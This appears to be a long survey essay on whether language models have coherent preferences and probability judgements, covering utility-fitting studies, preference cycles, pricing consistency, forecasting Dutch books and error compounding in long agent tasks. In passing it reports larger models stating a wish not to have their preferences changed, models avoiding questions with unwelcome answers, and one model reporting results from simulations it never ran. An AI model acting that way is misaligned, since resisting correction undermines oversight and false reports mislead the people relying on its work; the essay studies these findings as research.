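In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 that included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and allowed only the answers A and B. Models often favour whichever option comes first, so the team presented each pair in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

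They then fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It assumes that each outcome has an average utility μ, and that its value to the agent at any given moment scatters around μ with standard deviation σ. The agent picks whichever outcome has the higher value at that moment, so

P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)],

where Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. Φ(0) is 50 per cent, Φ(1) is 84 per cent and Φ(2) is 98 per cent. Suppose the fitted values for three outcomes are these:

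| Outcome | μ | σ |
|---|---|---|
| The model receives a parrot | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| The model receives a kayak | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Global poverty falls by 10 per cent | 3.0 | 0.8 |

The model should choose the kayak over the parrot with probability Φ(0.8/1), or 79 per cent, and the fall in poverty over the kayak 98 per cent of the time. The same values imply that it will choose the fall in poverty over the parrot 99 per cent of the time, even if nobody has asked it about that pair. With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs but only 1,000 numbers to fit, so inconsistent choices would be hard to predict this way. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the values to some pairs and counted how often those values predicted the model's more frequent choice in others.

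The team mostly used scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, as a proxy for capability. Models with higher scores chose more decisively, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices more accurately. Their preferences were also less often circular, as when a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. For the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen triples were circular, compared with 25 per cent for an agent that chooses by flipping coins.

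In more capable models, the utility of a gamble, such as a 50 per cent chance of $100, was also closer to its expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. This held even when a model had to estimate the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election roughly matched the average over the possible candidates. In 20 small two-step scenarios, the larger models valued the first step roughly according to where it was likely to lead, which is close to Wentworth's requirement that value estimates be consistent across steps. The match disappeared when the probabilities were replaced with unrealistic ones.

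Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models and become more coherent as the models grow.

### What few cycles leave open

Circular preferences are easier to avoid when the agent values the outcomes very differently. If every comparison were equally difficult, an agent that formed circles in only 1 per cent of triples would have to follow its own ranking in about 99 choices out of 100. But an agent that can hardly decide between a kayak and a parrot will still rarely form a circle from a kayak, a parrot and a fall in global poverty, because it would have to mistakenly choose the kayak or the parrot over the fall in poverty. A varied list of outcomes contains many triples like this.

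The forced choice also makes it hard to learn whether preferences are complete. If the woman who couldn't compare the Fabergé egg with the wedding album always named the album, she would look entirely decisive. Mazeika and colleagues treat growing decisiveness as a sign of growing completeness, but acknowledge that decisive answers might still be arranged at random, so they also counted circles.

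One of their results suggests that models' goals may not be stable. They offered models $1,000 now or a different sum up to five years later, and worked out how steeply each model discounted the future, leaving out models whose answers produced no consistent curve. For larger models, a hyperbolic curve fitted better and an exponential curve fitted worse. The team interprets this as considerable weight on the future, but hyperbolic discounting also tends to produce changes of mind. Suppose a model values a payment at its amount divided by 1 + 0.1 × the number of months until it arrives. It prefers $1,000 today to $1,050 in a month, which it values at $955. But it prefers $1,050 in 13 months, which it values at $457, to $1,000 in 12 months, which it values at $455. If it waited a year and discounted in the same way, it would switch to the smaller sum. The experiment didn't test whether models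 would switch.

Larger models also said more strongly that they would rather not have their preferences reversed in the future. A model could state this preference for goal stability even while its goals changed from one context to the next.

### Seven versions of the same outcome

A fitted utility function describes choices among a fixed list of outcomes. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested whether a model's preferences extend sensibly to outcomes that aren't on the list. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B, except in unusual cases, which the researchers tried to screen out.

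For each outcome selected from Mazeika's list, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions, changing only one property. The seven versions form a ladder, which might run from a generator that barely works to one that never fails. Human reviewers corrected some of the ladders, and GPT-5.5 then checked whether the order of the versions was clear, leaving 100 ladders. Each tested model compared all seven versions on each ladder with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. This produced 3,000 curves per model. A curve shows how often the model preferred each of the seven versions of one outcome to one statement.

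A curve passes if it never falls as the outcome improves. For example, a curve that runs 10, 20, 35, 50, 65, 75 and 90 per cent passes, but it would fail if the fifth figure were 45 per cent. On average, only 59.5 per cent of a model's curves passed. Six models took the test both with and without reasoning before they answered.

| Model | Curves that pass, reasoning off | Curves that pass, reasoning on |
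|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The scores didn't rise steadily with size. In the GPT-5.4 family, the middle-sized model did best both with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, passed 60 per cent of the time without reasoning, slightly more often than the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, may make the small model's preferences more coherent.

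Reasoning made more difference than size. The smallest GPT-5.4 model with reasoning did better than the largest one without it. But GLM-4.5 Hybrid did worse with reasoning.

These pass rates make the models look worse than a count of individual mistakes would, because a single dip anywhere in a curve fails it. If dips were independent and equally likely at each of the six steps, a pass rate of 58.6 per cent would mean a dip at about 8.5 per cent of steps, and 80.1 per cent would mean one at about 3.6 per cent. The curves mostly rose. In 77 per cent of cases, a statistical test found that a model's choices followed the order of the versions more closely than chance would explain.

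The failures are still hard to explain as confusion about which version is better. When GPT-5.4 with reasoning saw two versions of an outcome side by side, it chose the better one 99.4 per cent of the time, but its choices didn't reliably reflect that preference when each version was compared with something else.

The strict test can also be too lenient, because a flat curve passes. A model that always chose a fall in global poverty over the generator, whatever the generator's quality, would pass on that curve. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, but its average curve was notably flat, and its choices followed the order of the versions less often than those of any other model. For all three GPT-5.4 models, reasoning raised the pass rate but made a significant upward trend less common. Reasoning may therefore help partly by making choices firmer, which leaves fewer chances for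 a dip, rather than by making values better ordered. Opus may also have had an advantage because it wrote the ladders.

With reasoning, models had an average pass rate of 89 per cent on ladders about life and species but only 39 per cent on those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that people disagree more about freedom and religion, and that models reproduce the disagreement in their training text. Their guess is reasonable, but they used only four ladders about life and species, three about personal freedom and one about religion.

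### Tasks that the model has to perform

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made models carry out what they chose, because answering A or B to a question about global poverty has no consequences for the model. They tested 20 models from ten providers. In one experiment, a model picked which of two questions to answer, mostly real ones from the website Quora. In another, it picked one of two work assignments from GDPval, a set of tasks drawn from 44 occupations, and then started on it. The team stopped the work after 300 tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word) to save money, but the models didn't know this would happen.

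Wang's team measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. On the Quora questions, more capable models had fewer cycles in their preferences, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate. They also had stronger preferences, with a correlation of 0.51 between capability and the average distance of the fitted choice probabilities from 50 per cent.

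Some of the fall in cycles had little to do with what the models valued. Each trial put the options in a random order, so a model that always picked the first option would form circles as often as a coin-flipper. Several of the models had a strong bias towards one position. Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis without them:

| Tasks | Models left | Correlation between capability and cycles | Significant at 5%? |
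|---|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | 14 | −0.60 | Yes |
| GDPval assignments | 13 | −0.25 | No |

Even the remaining Quora result loses significance when the team correlates ranks instead of values. Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models, since a model with circular preferences is incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for predicting how a model will behave when someone offers it two tasks. But it doesn't show whether capable models have better-ordered values, because a model's preferences can become less circular just because it stops favouring the first option. Mazeika's team avoided much of this problem by averaging over both orders of the options.

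The models also had preferences that their developers probably didn't intend. They chose the shorter of two versions of a task more often when the work was tedious, like sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, like inventing metaphors. This difference grew with capability. Models also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because a model that avoids such questions doesn't need to flatter anyone.

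In another experiment, models had tools and up to ten turns to do whatever they wanted. More capable models covered more topics per session, with a correlation of 0.56. This fits the suggestion in the LessWrong thread that capable agents take up more unrelated projects. But the more capable models also used more turns, so they may have covered more topics just because they did more work.

### One ranking or several

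Mazeika's method treats inconsistent answers as noise around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that the inconsistencies are too structured to be noise. They asked seven models to compare 50 items in each of four sets: jokes, people whom a runaway car might hit, the populations of US cities, and the half-lives of radioactive isotopes.

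Their test uses a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. It says that if x beats y at least half the time, and y beats z at least half the time, then x must beat z at least as often as the larger of those two rates:

P(x over z) ≥ max[P(x over y), P(y over z)].

For example, if joke A beats joke B 60 per cent of the time, and B beats joke C 80 per cent of the time, then A must beat C at least 80 per cent of the time. A single ranking with equal noise on every item always meets this condition, because the gap between A and C is at least as large as the gap between A and B or between B and C.

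In nearly every case, the models' answers violated the condition more than sampling noise could explain, and the result held when the wording and order of the options were kept fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model draws each answer from one of several rankings. Each ranking is consistent, but drawing from several can produce circular preferences, as the three managers' majority vote did. The researchers call this a parliament of thoughts and suggest that it comes from training on text by millions of people with incompatible values.

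To test the idea, they held back a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted those answers from the rest. A mixture of up to five rankings predicted at least as well as a single one in most cases, with the largest gains for the runaway car and the half-lives. They also estimated the effective number of rankings that each model used, which is 2 for two equally common rankings but about 1.4 if their weights are 90 and 10 per cent. For the runaway car, the estimates ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The higher estimates are less reliable, because in trials on artificial data the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five.

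A model can have several rankings without having several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, which isn't a difference in values. The mixture also doesn't explain every violation. For Gemma 4 31B and the runaway car, the method found one ranking, but the model's answers violated the condition more than a single equally noisy ranking would.

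The test doesn't fully refute Mazeika's approach either, because the Thurstonian model allows some outcomes to have more noise than others. Suppose a kayak has a utility of 1 and a canoe 0, both with hardly any noise, while a parrot has a utility of −0.5 with a standard deviation of 2. The kayak beats the canoe almost every time, and the canoe beats the parrot 60 per cent of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity then requires the kayak to beat the parrot almost every time, but under the Thurstonian model it does so only 77 per cent of the time. A single ranking with unequal noise can therefore fail the test. It can't produce a circle of majority choices like the one with the athlete, because the outcome with the higher average always wins more than half the time. Chawla's team compared its mixture only with single rankings that had equal noise, so it is unknown how much better the mixture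 predicts than Mazeika's model would.

The results show no clear relationship between capability and the number of rankings a model used. The larger and newer Gemma model used fewer rankings than the older one for the runaway car (1.00 against 1.93), but more for jokes (3.12 against 1.00). The seven models are also too few, and too similar in size, to show a trend.

### Prices that don't add up

A model can rank options consistently and still be inconsistent about how much better one is than another. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models what a described person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. In one version, they asked for the most the person would pay for a single item. In the other, they gave two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person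 indifferent between them.

Suppose a model answers that a traveller would pay up to $400 for a morning flight and $300 for an evening one. The morning flight costs $350 and the evening one $220. The traveller would gain $50 of value from the morning flight and $80 from the evening one, so the evening flight could cost $30 more before the two were equally good. If the model also answers that the evening flight would have to be $20 cheaper for the two to be equally good, its answers differ by $50 and imply different choices.

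Ford and colleagues asked every question 15 times and compared the average answers, so random variation between runs can't explain large differences. For each model, they made 48 comparisons between the two ways of asking. The answers differed significantly in 42 to 88 per cent of these comparisons, depending on the model, and clearly favoured opposite options in 2 to 12.5 per cent.

The team also looked for the set of dollar values that best fitted each model's answers. The average error was about 2 to 6 per cent of the price for flights and apartments, but 19 to 45 per cent for hotels. For each of the six models, no single set of values could account for all the answers.

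The three proprietary models had smaller errors than the three open ones for apartments and hotels, but not consistently for flights. The study wasn't designed to test the effect of capability, and the errors include some remaining sampling noise. The models were also judging for somebody else, so their answers may reveal more about how they estimate prices than about what they prefer. People also answer questions like these inconsistently, and Ford's team had no human results for comparison.

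*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* and similar studies tested models with budget experiments like those used on people. Mazeika and colleagues accept that such experiments show models can choose rationally in small, constrained tasks, but they consider a handful of budget decisions too narrow to reveal a general system of values. A model can pass by following a simple habit, such as always choosing the blue account in the Dutch experiment. A shopper who always spends half the budget on each of two goods also gets a perfect score, because this maximises the product of the two quantities. A model could follow that rule without any view about the goods.

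### Whether models act on what they prefer

All of these tests could find orderly preferences in a model that never acts on them. Even what models say shows signs of inconsistency. Mazeika and colleagues inferred from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but the model may deny any such preference when asked directly. In another test, which also measured only what models say, they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and checked whether the answer was the option with the highest fitted utility. The share of such answers rose with capability and exceeded 60 per cent for the largest models.

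Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model works harder for outcomes it prefers. They first repeated Mazeika's procedure with seven models and four kinds of outcome: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals and adopting policies. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of choices on held-out pairs, and at least 88.9 per cent for every combination of model and outcome type.

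The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described the task as a competition in which a sponsor had promised to fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other models compared the two pieces of writing without being told which outcome had been promised for each. The researchers also tried several other changes to the prompt.

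| Change to the prompt | How often its version won |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome instead of a less preferred one | 51.2% |
| An appeal to make a strong effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

Models wrote no detectably better essays when success would lead to an outcome they preferred. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 48.7 to 53.6 per cent, so any effect is probably much smaller than that of asking for more effort. Larger gaps in utility didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing. The essays were no better when success would save 1,000 lives than when nothing was at stake.

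The other prompts help to rule out simple explanations. The models weren't already doing their best, since they wrote better when asked to try harder. They also didn't ignore promised outcomes altogether, since harmful ones made their work worse. (The researchers chose outcomes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so this may be a trained reaction and not a preference of the model's own.)

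Zhou and Ackerman conclude that choosing an outcome consistently isn't evidence that it motivates a model. This is right about effort, but preferences can also affect which action an agent takes. A translator may care a lot about which charity receives a donation and still translate equally well whichever one benefits. Zhou and Ackerman's models never had to choose between acting for the outcome they preferred and acting for the other. Wang's models had to do the tasks they chose, and their choices were fairly orderly, but nobody had first asked them which of those tasks they preferred. Neither experiment therefore fully measures say-do agreement.

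Studies that more directly compare models' stated values with their behavior give mixed results. Zhou and Ackerman report that Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and some of their refusals, but did not reliably predict how well they performed tasks. Wang and colleagues report that Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) found a substantial gap between the values models state and the actions they choose, and that Huang and colleagues (2026) found that models agree almost perfectly on stated values but often behave differently.

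The "action" in an experiment can be little more than another answer. Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models whether it was acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then told the models that they controlled the trolley. Wang and colleagues object that the second case was just as hypothetical as the first, because no model could plausibly have believed that it controlled a trolley.

### Why the tests disagree

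Suppose a model had memorised an arbitrary ranking of Mazeika's 500 outcomes. Its preferences would never be circular, and a utility function fitted to some of its choices would predict the rest. But its ranking wouldn't include improved versions of the outcomes, so it could rank a better generator below a worse one and fail Ajayi's test. A different model might rank every new version correctly and still give conflicting prices, because a correct order doesn't determine how much better one option is than another. A model could also have flawless rankings and prices without trying any harder to bring about the outcomes it ranks highest.

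The evidence that preference coherence rises with capability comes mostly from counting cycles in models' preferences and fitting utilities to a fixed list of options. Mazeika's and Wang's results agree on these measures, although Mazeika's models only stated their preferences and Wang's had to perform the tasks they chose. Nobody has found a similar steady rise in how well preferences extend to improved outcomes, and the studies of prices and incentives tested too few models to look for one.

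The range of models may also matter. Mazeika's and Wang's trends run from weak models to strong ones, and some of the weak models have elementary faults, such as favouring whichever option comes first. A model without those faults may have few preference cycles left to remove, even if it still misplaces improved outcomes. GDPval cycles show no clear trend among the less biased models, which fits this explanation, but 13 models are too few to confirm it. Testing all 20 of Wang's models on Ajayi's ladders, and scoring both the dips and the flat curves, would show whether the two kinds of consistency improve together.

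## Experiments on the probability judgements of language models

Before 2028, researchers can check whether a model's forecasts about that year are consistent with each other, though not whether they are accurate. In separate conversations, they ask the model for the probability of an event, of its negation, of both it and a second event happening, and of the event given that another happens. If the answers break the laws of probability, then whatever happens in 2028, they can't all be right.

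### Distance from valid probabilities

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measure incoherence by finding the valid set of probabilities closest to a model's answers and reporting the largest change that any one answer needs. Ben, who gave rain a 60 per cent chance and a dry day 50 per cent, would score 5 points. His answers add up to 110 per cent, and lowering each by 5 points, to 55 and 45 per cent, keeps the largest change as small as possible.

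This distance is also the profit a bettor can guarantee for each £1 of tickets in a Dutch book. The bookmaker who sold Ben two £1 tickets gained 10p, or 5p per ticket. In one of Andrews and Sarkar's cases, a model put the chance that a share's return would fall in one range at 40 per cent, in the neighbouring range at 38.33 per cent, and in either at 81.67 per cent. The first two add up to only 78.33 per cent, and spreading the gap of 3.34 points over the three answers gives a distance of about 1.1 points.

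Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use a score that gives more weight to errors near certainty. They imagine a market that offers the forecaster's probabilities as prices, and calculate the profit that a trader could guarantee. If the forecaster gives an event probability p and its negation probability q,

score = −2 log[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)].

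Probabilities of 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its negation score 0.010, while 0.89 and 0.01 score 0.057, although both pairs miss a total of 1 by 0.1. The larger score makes sense because the 0.89 implies that the event has about a 1 in 9 chance of not happening, whereas the 0.01 implies a 1 in 100 chance. A check counted as failed if it scored 0.01 or more.

### Consistent forecasters and accurate ones

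Paleka's team turned questions from two forecasting websites and from news articles into 5,000 sets of related questions. They tested forecasters built on eight models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Every question was settled between the end of the models' training data and September 2024, so the team could also compute each forecaster's Brier score, the average squared error of its probabilities.

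Overall, the less consistent forecasters were also less accurate. The correlation between inconsistency and Brier score was 0.62 on the website questions and 0.49 on the news questions, but it varied a lot between the ten checks. The table also shows whether a forecaster that answered 50 per cent to every question would pass each check.

| Rule | Does 50% every time pass? | Correlation with error, website questions | Correlation with error, news questions |
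|---|---|---|---|
| A and not-A add up to 1 | Yes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two wordings of A get the same probability | Yes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| If A implies B, B is at least as likely as A | Yes | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | Yes | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| P(A and B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | Yes | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P(A or B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | Yes | 0.14 | −0.24 |
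| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | No | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | No | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule for three events | No | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| P(A) is the weighted average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B) | Yes | 0.20 | −0.11 |

A forecaster that always answers 50 per cent passes seven of the ten checks without using any knowledge of the world. On the news questions, the three checks it fails are the three that correlate best with accuracy. That may be because a forecaster can't pass them just by hedging. For example, if a forecaster gives A a 50 per cent chance, and B a 50 per cent chance given A, the product rule requires it to give A and B together a 25 per cent chance.

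A forecaster could pass all ten checks and still know nothing, since coherent beliefs can be very inaccurate. But probabilities that match the true frequencies must be coherent, because frequencies obey the laws of probability.

### The human pattern in early models

Models from 2023 broke the laws of probability in much the same way as people do. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2 about 24 pairs of events, such as a rainy day and a cold day in England. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, including these:

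P(A) + P(B) − P(A or B) − P(A and B)

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

In experiments with people, sums like the four-term one average close to zero, while sums like the three-term one average above zero. Sums with two more positive terms than negative ones are about twice as far from zero as sums like the three-term one. The models' answers showed the same pattern.

A pull towards 50 per cent would explain it. Suppose someone's underlying beliefs are coherent, with a 40 per cent chance of rain, 20 per cent of a cold day without rain, and 60 per cent of rain or cold. If each answer they give is 80 per cent of the belief plus 10 points, they will say 42, 26 and 58 per cent, and the sum with three terms will be 42 + 26 − 58 = 10 points instead of 0. In the sum with four terms, the added 10 points in each answer cancel out.

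The Bayesian Sampler, a theory of human judgement, offers an explanation for the pull. It holds that people imagine a few cases, count how often the event happens, and combine the count with a vague prior expectation. Someone who imagines eight cases and adds one success and one failure for the prior will, on average, give the answers in the example. Zhu and Griffiths conjecture that learning to predict the next word leads models to do something similar, though their experiment didn't test this mechanism.

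The larger model in each family deviated less from zero, and its answers to a repeated question varied less. None of the four models was fully coherent.

Whether newer models share the human pattern is less clear. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) asked eight reasoning models how likely various conclusions were, and the spread of the models' answers consistently failed to match that of human participants. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports the opposite trend on a different kind of task. Across 38 models and 383 reasoning problems, the share of a model's errors that matched predicted human fallacies rose with its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers.

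### Newer models and hidden causes

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models on a harder problem, where they had to infer something the prompt didn't state. In one item, several newspapers report on whether a textile plant will close, and each newspaper is either careful or careless. From its record, the correct probability that one of them is careful is 25.8 per cent. The plant has an 11.4 per cent chance of closing if that newspaper is careful and 37.4 per cent if it is careless, so

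P(closes) = 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation and compared the model's direct answer with the probability its other answers implied. The two differed on average by only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller and faster model, was about three times as inconsistent as Opus on the log-odds scale, which gives more weight to differences near 0 and 100 per cent.

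Nearly all the models passed simpler checks, such as whether the probabilities of "careful" and "careless" add up to 1. This is a large improvement on o1-mini, an early reasoning model that failed more than half of Paleka and colleagues' negation checks. But Potash's questions came with the evidence needed to work out an answer, while o1-mini had to forecast real events, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better models.

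The remaining errors also differed in direction between models. Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than its other answers implied, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's tended to be lower. A single bias, such as the pull towards 50 per cent, doesn't easily explain both.

Some of the inconsistency was only noise. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but GLM's changed mostly with the wording of the question, so averaging answers to several wordings should reduce it. More of Gemini's gap remained whichever wording Potash used. A model can therefore have high cross-sample consistency and still lack probabilistic coherence. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which a model called Jev had to say whether a person was more likely to have a certain job or to have that job and belong to an activist group. Jev answered the original version of this well-known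 problem correctly all 500 times and an edited version wrongly all 500 times. It may have learned the answer to the original.

### How the question is put

The same model can be coherent or incoherent depending on whether its other answers are in the conversation. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested three models on 30 sets of related forecasts. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, almost every combination of model and rule produced Dutch books in more than half the cases. When they asked the related questions in one conversation, the rate dropped to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

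Andrews and Sarkar found the same with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025. They asked it about 14 overlapping events involving the next day's return on a share. Asking about all 14 at once removed nearly all the incoherence. Averaging five separate attempts helped only a little, because 95 per cent of the answers were the same every time.

The model evidently can apply the rules when it sees all the questions together. But it could be adjusting its answers to one another as it writes them, so this doesn't show that it has a coherent set of beliefs that it otherwise fails to report. Zhu and Yan (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, extracted probabilities from inside open models that were more coherent than the ones the models stated. Some of that coherence comes from their method, which builds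 in the rule that the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1.

Irrelevant remarks can make a model's probabilities much less coherent. Andrews and Sarkar added a short note from the user to each question, for example that the user's phone battery was at 70 per cent. Most of the notes increased incoherence, and the largest increases came from notes in which the user made an uninformed guess of 70 per cent or said they felt optimistic. A model that moves every answer towards 70 per cent might raise its probabilities for an event and its negation from a coherent 50 per cent each to an incoherent 55 per cent each.

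Reasoning before answering helps models judge probabilities in some tasks. Filbry and colleagues had models play Twenty Questions and compared the models' beliefs about the hidden animal with what the models' own judgements of each clue implied. All three models that could reason were more consistent when they did. In another game, models had to identify an invented protein from experimental results, using probabilities stated in the prompt. Without reasoning, they gave the right protein much less probability than an ideal calculation would, but with reasoning they came close to the correct figures. In a harder version that required a computer simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results from simulations it had never run, but it matched the ideal calculation once it could run code.

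Longer reasoning doesn't always make a model more coherent, though. The two most coherent models in Potash's study wrote the least before answering, about 400 to 500 tokens, while DeepSeek V4-Pro wrote about 16,900 and came third. Wordings of a question that led a model to reason for longer did not produce more coherent answers. Whether reasoning is turned on may matter more than its length.

### Does coherence rise with capability?

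The clearest trend with model size comes from *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025). They gave models statements such as "I prefer reading social observers" and measured how far each statement shifted the odds that the speaker's favourite author was Jane Austen rather than Shakespeare. They compared this with the shift required by Bayes' theorem, given the probability the model assigned to the statement for a fan of each author. The correlation between actual and required shifts was 0.66 for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 0.74 for one with 8 billion. Across all the models, this correlation rose with the logarithm of the parameter count (r = 0.906) and with scores on four of six benchmarks.

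A model can have a high correlation and still update by the wrong amount. If the evidence should multiply the odds by 4, 9 or 16, a model that multiplies them by 2, 3 or 4 would have a perfect correlation, because on a logarithmic scale it always moves half as far as it should. All the models moved too little. An earlier study by Fluri and colleagues, which measured the size of the errors, found no improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in consistency with Bayes' theorem. Imran's team tested only models of up to 14 billion parameters that had no training beyond predicting text, so the trend may not extend to current chatbots.

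Andrews and Sarkar compared 15 models, including much stronger ones. Incoherence varied about a hundredfold, from 0.2 points for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B was about a year older than GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which were less coherent. The team used each provider's default reasoning setting, which may explain part of the difference.

I think these results support the moderate claim that probabilistic coherence tends to rise with capability from weak models to strong ones, especially within a model family. Zhu and Griffiths, Imran's team and Potash all found this in some form. Among strong models, the ranking by coherence is much less predictable, and changing how the question is asked can affect coherence more than changing the model. This evidence is also broader than the falling rate of preference cycles, because these studies test several laws of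 probability.

### Whether consistency makes forecasts better

Andrews and Sarkar found that ranking their 15 models by coherence gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy (rank correlation 0.91). This doesn't establish that coherence causes accuracy, because a better model may do both well, as Paleka and colleagues acknowledge about their own results. In their data, inconsistency was a slightly better predictor of forecasting error than errors on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (0.62 against 0.55 on the website questions, and 0.49 against 0.38 on the news questions), but they compared few forecasters.

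They also tried to make a forecaster more consistent. Their program asked GPT-4o-mini a question and some related ones, found the consistent probabilities that would guarantee the largest profit in bets against its answers, and returned the adjusted answer to the original question. If the model gave 50 per cent for an event and 60 per cent for its negation, the adjusted figures would be about 45 and 55 per cent. The adjustment made the forecasts more consistent on the checks it was designed for, but it didn't reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other checks.

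This is consistent with a theorem that Zhu and Griffiths cite, which says that for any incoherent set of probabilities there is a coherent set closer to the truth. The theorem concerns the whole set, so it does not guarantee an improvement to someone who scores only the original question. If the event in the example happens, lowering its probability from 50 to 45 per cent makes that forecast worse. Lowering the probability of the negation from 60 to 55 per cent improves that forecast by slightly more, so the two together are better.

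Potash's results similarly show that an inconsistency is a useful warning of error but doesn't reveal which answer to change. Within every model, larger inconsistencies went with larger errors, partly because two conflicting answers can't both be right. But the answer implied by a model's other judgements was closer to the truth than its direct answer in fewer than half the cases, so replacing the direct answer with the implied one would often have made the forecast worse.

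Training a model for accuracy seems to improve its consistency. Andrews's earlier paper, *Revealed Rationality* (2026), cites work by Chandak and colleagues in which a model that learned from the outcomes of its forecasts also committed fewer violations on Paleka's checks. A model that learns how likely events really are will also get closer to a coherent set of probabilities, but training it only to make its answers agree could leave it with a set that is coherent but wrong.

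## Observations of AI agents on long tasks

In most experiments on language models, researchers ask one question at a time and compare the answers. An AI agent that repairs software or runs a shop takes hundreds of actions, and each action changes what it has to do next. Its long-horizon coherence depends on how often it makes mistakes and on what it does after making one.

### How small errors add up

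Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the other steps, and a single mistake ruins the task. The agent will complete a 100-step task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. At 99.9 per cent per step, the probability is 90 per cent.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this calculation around. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, the number of steps it can complete with success rate s is about

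H = ln(s) / ln(p).

| Reliability per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80 per cent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising an agent's accuracy on each step from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds less than one point to its score on a single-step test, but lets it finish tasks ten times as long. Short tests can therefore make progress look slower than it is.

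The formula assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake. If an agent that is 99 per cent reliable at each step catches and fixes nine mistakes out of ten, only 0.1 per cent of its steps leave a lasting error, and it will complete 100 steps about 90 per cent of the time. A coding agent can often do this by running its program and reading the error message. An agent that has wired money to the wrong supplier may not be able to undo the mistake.

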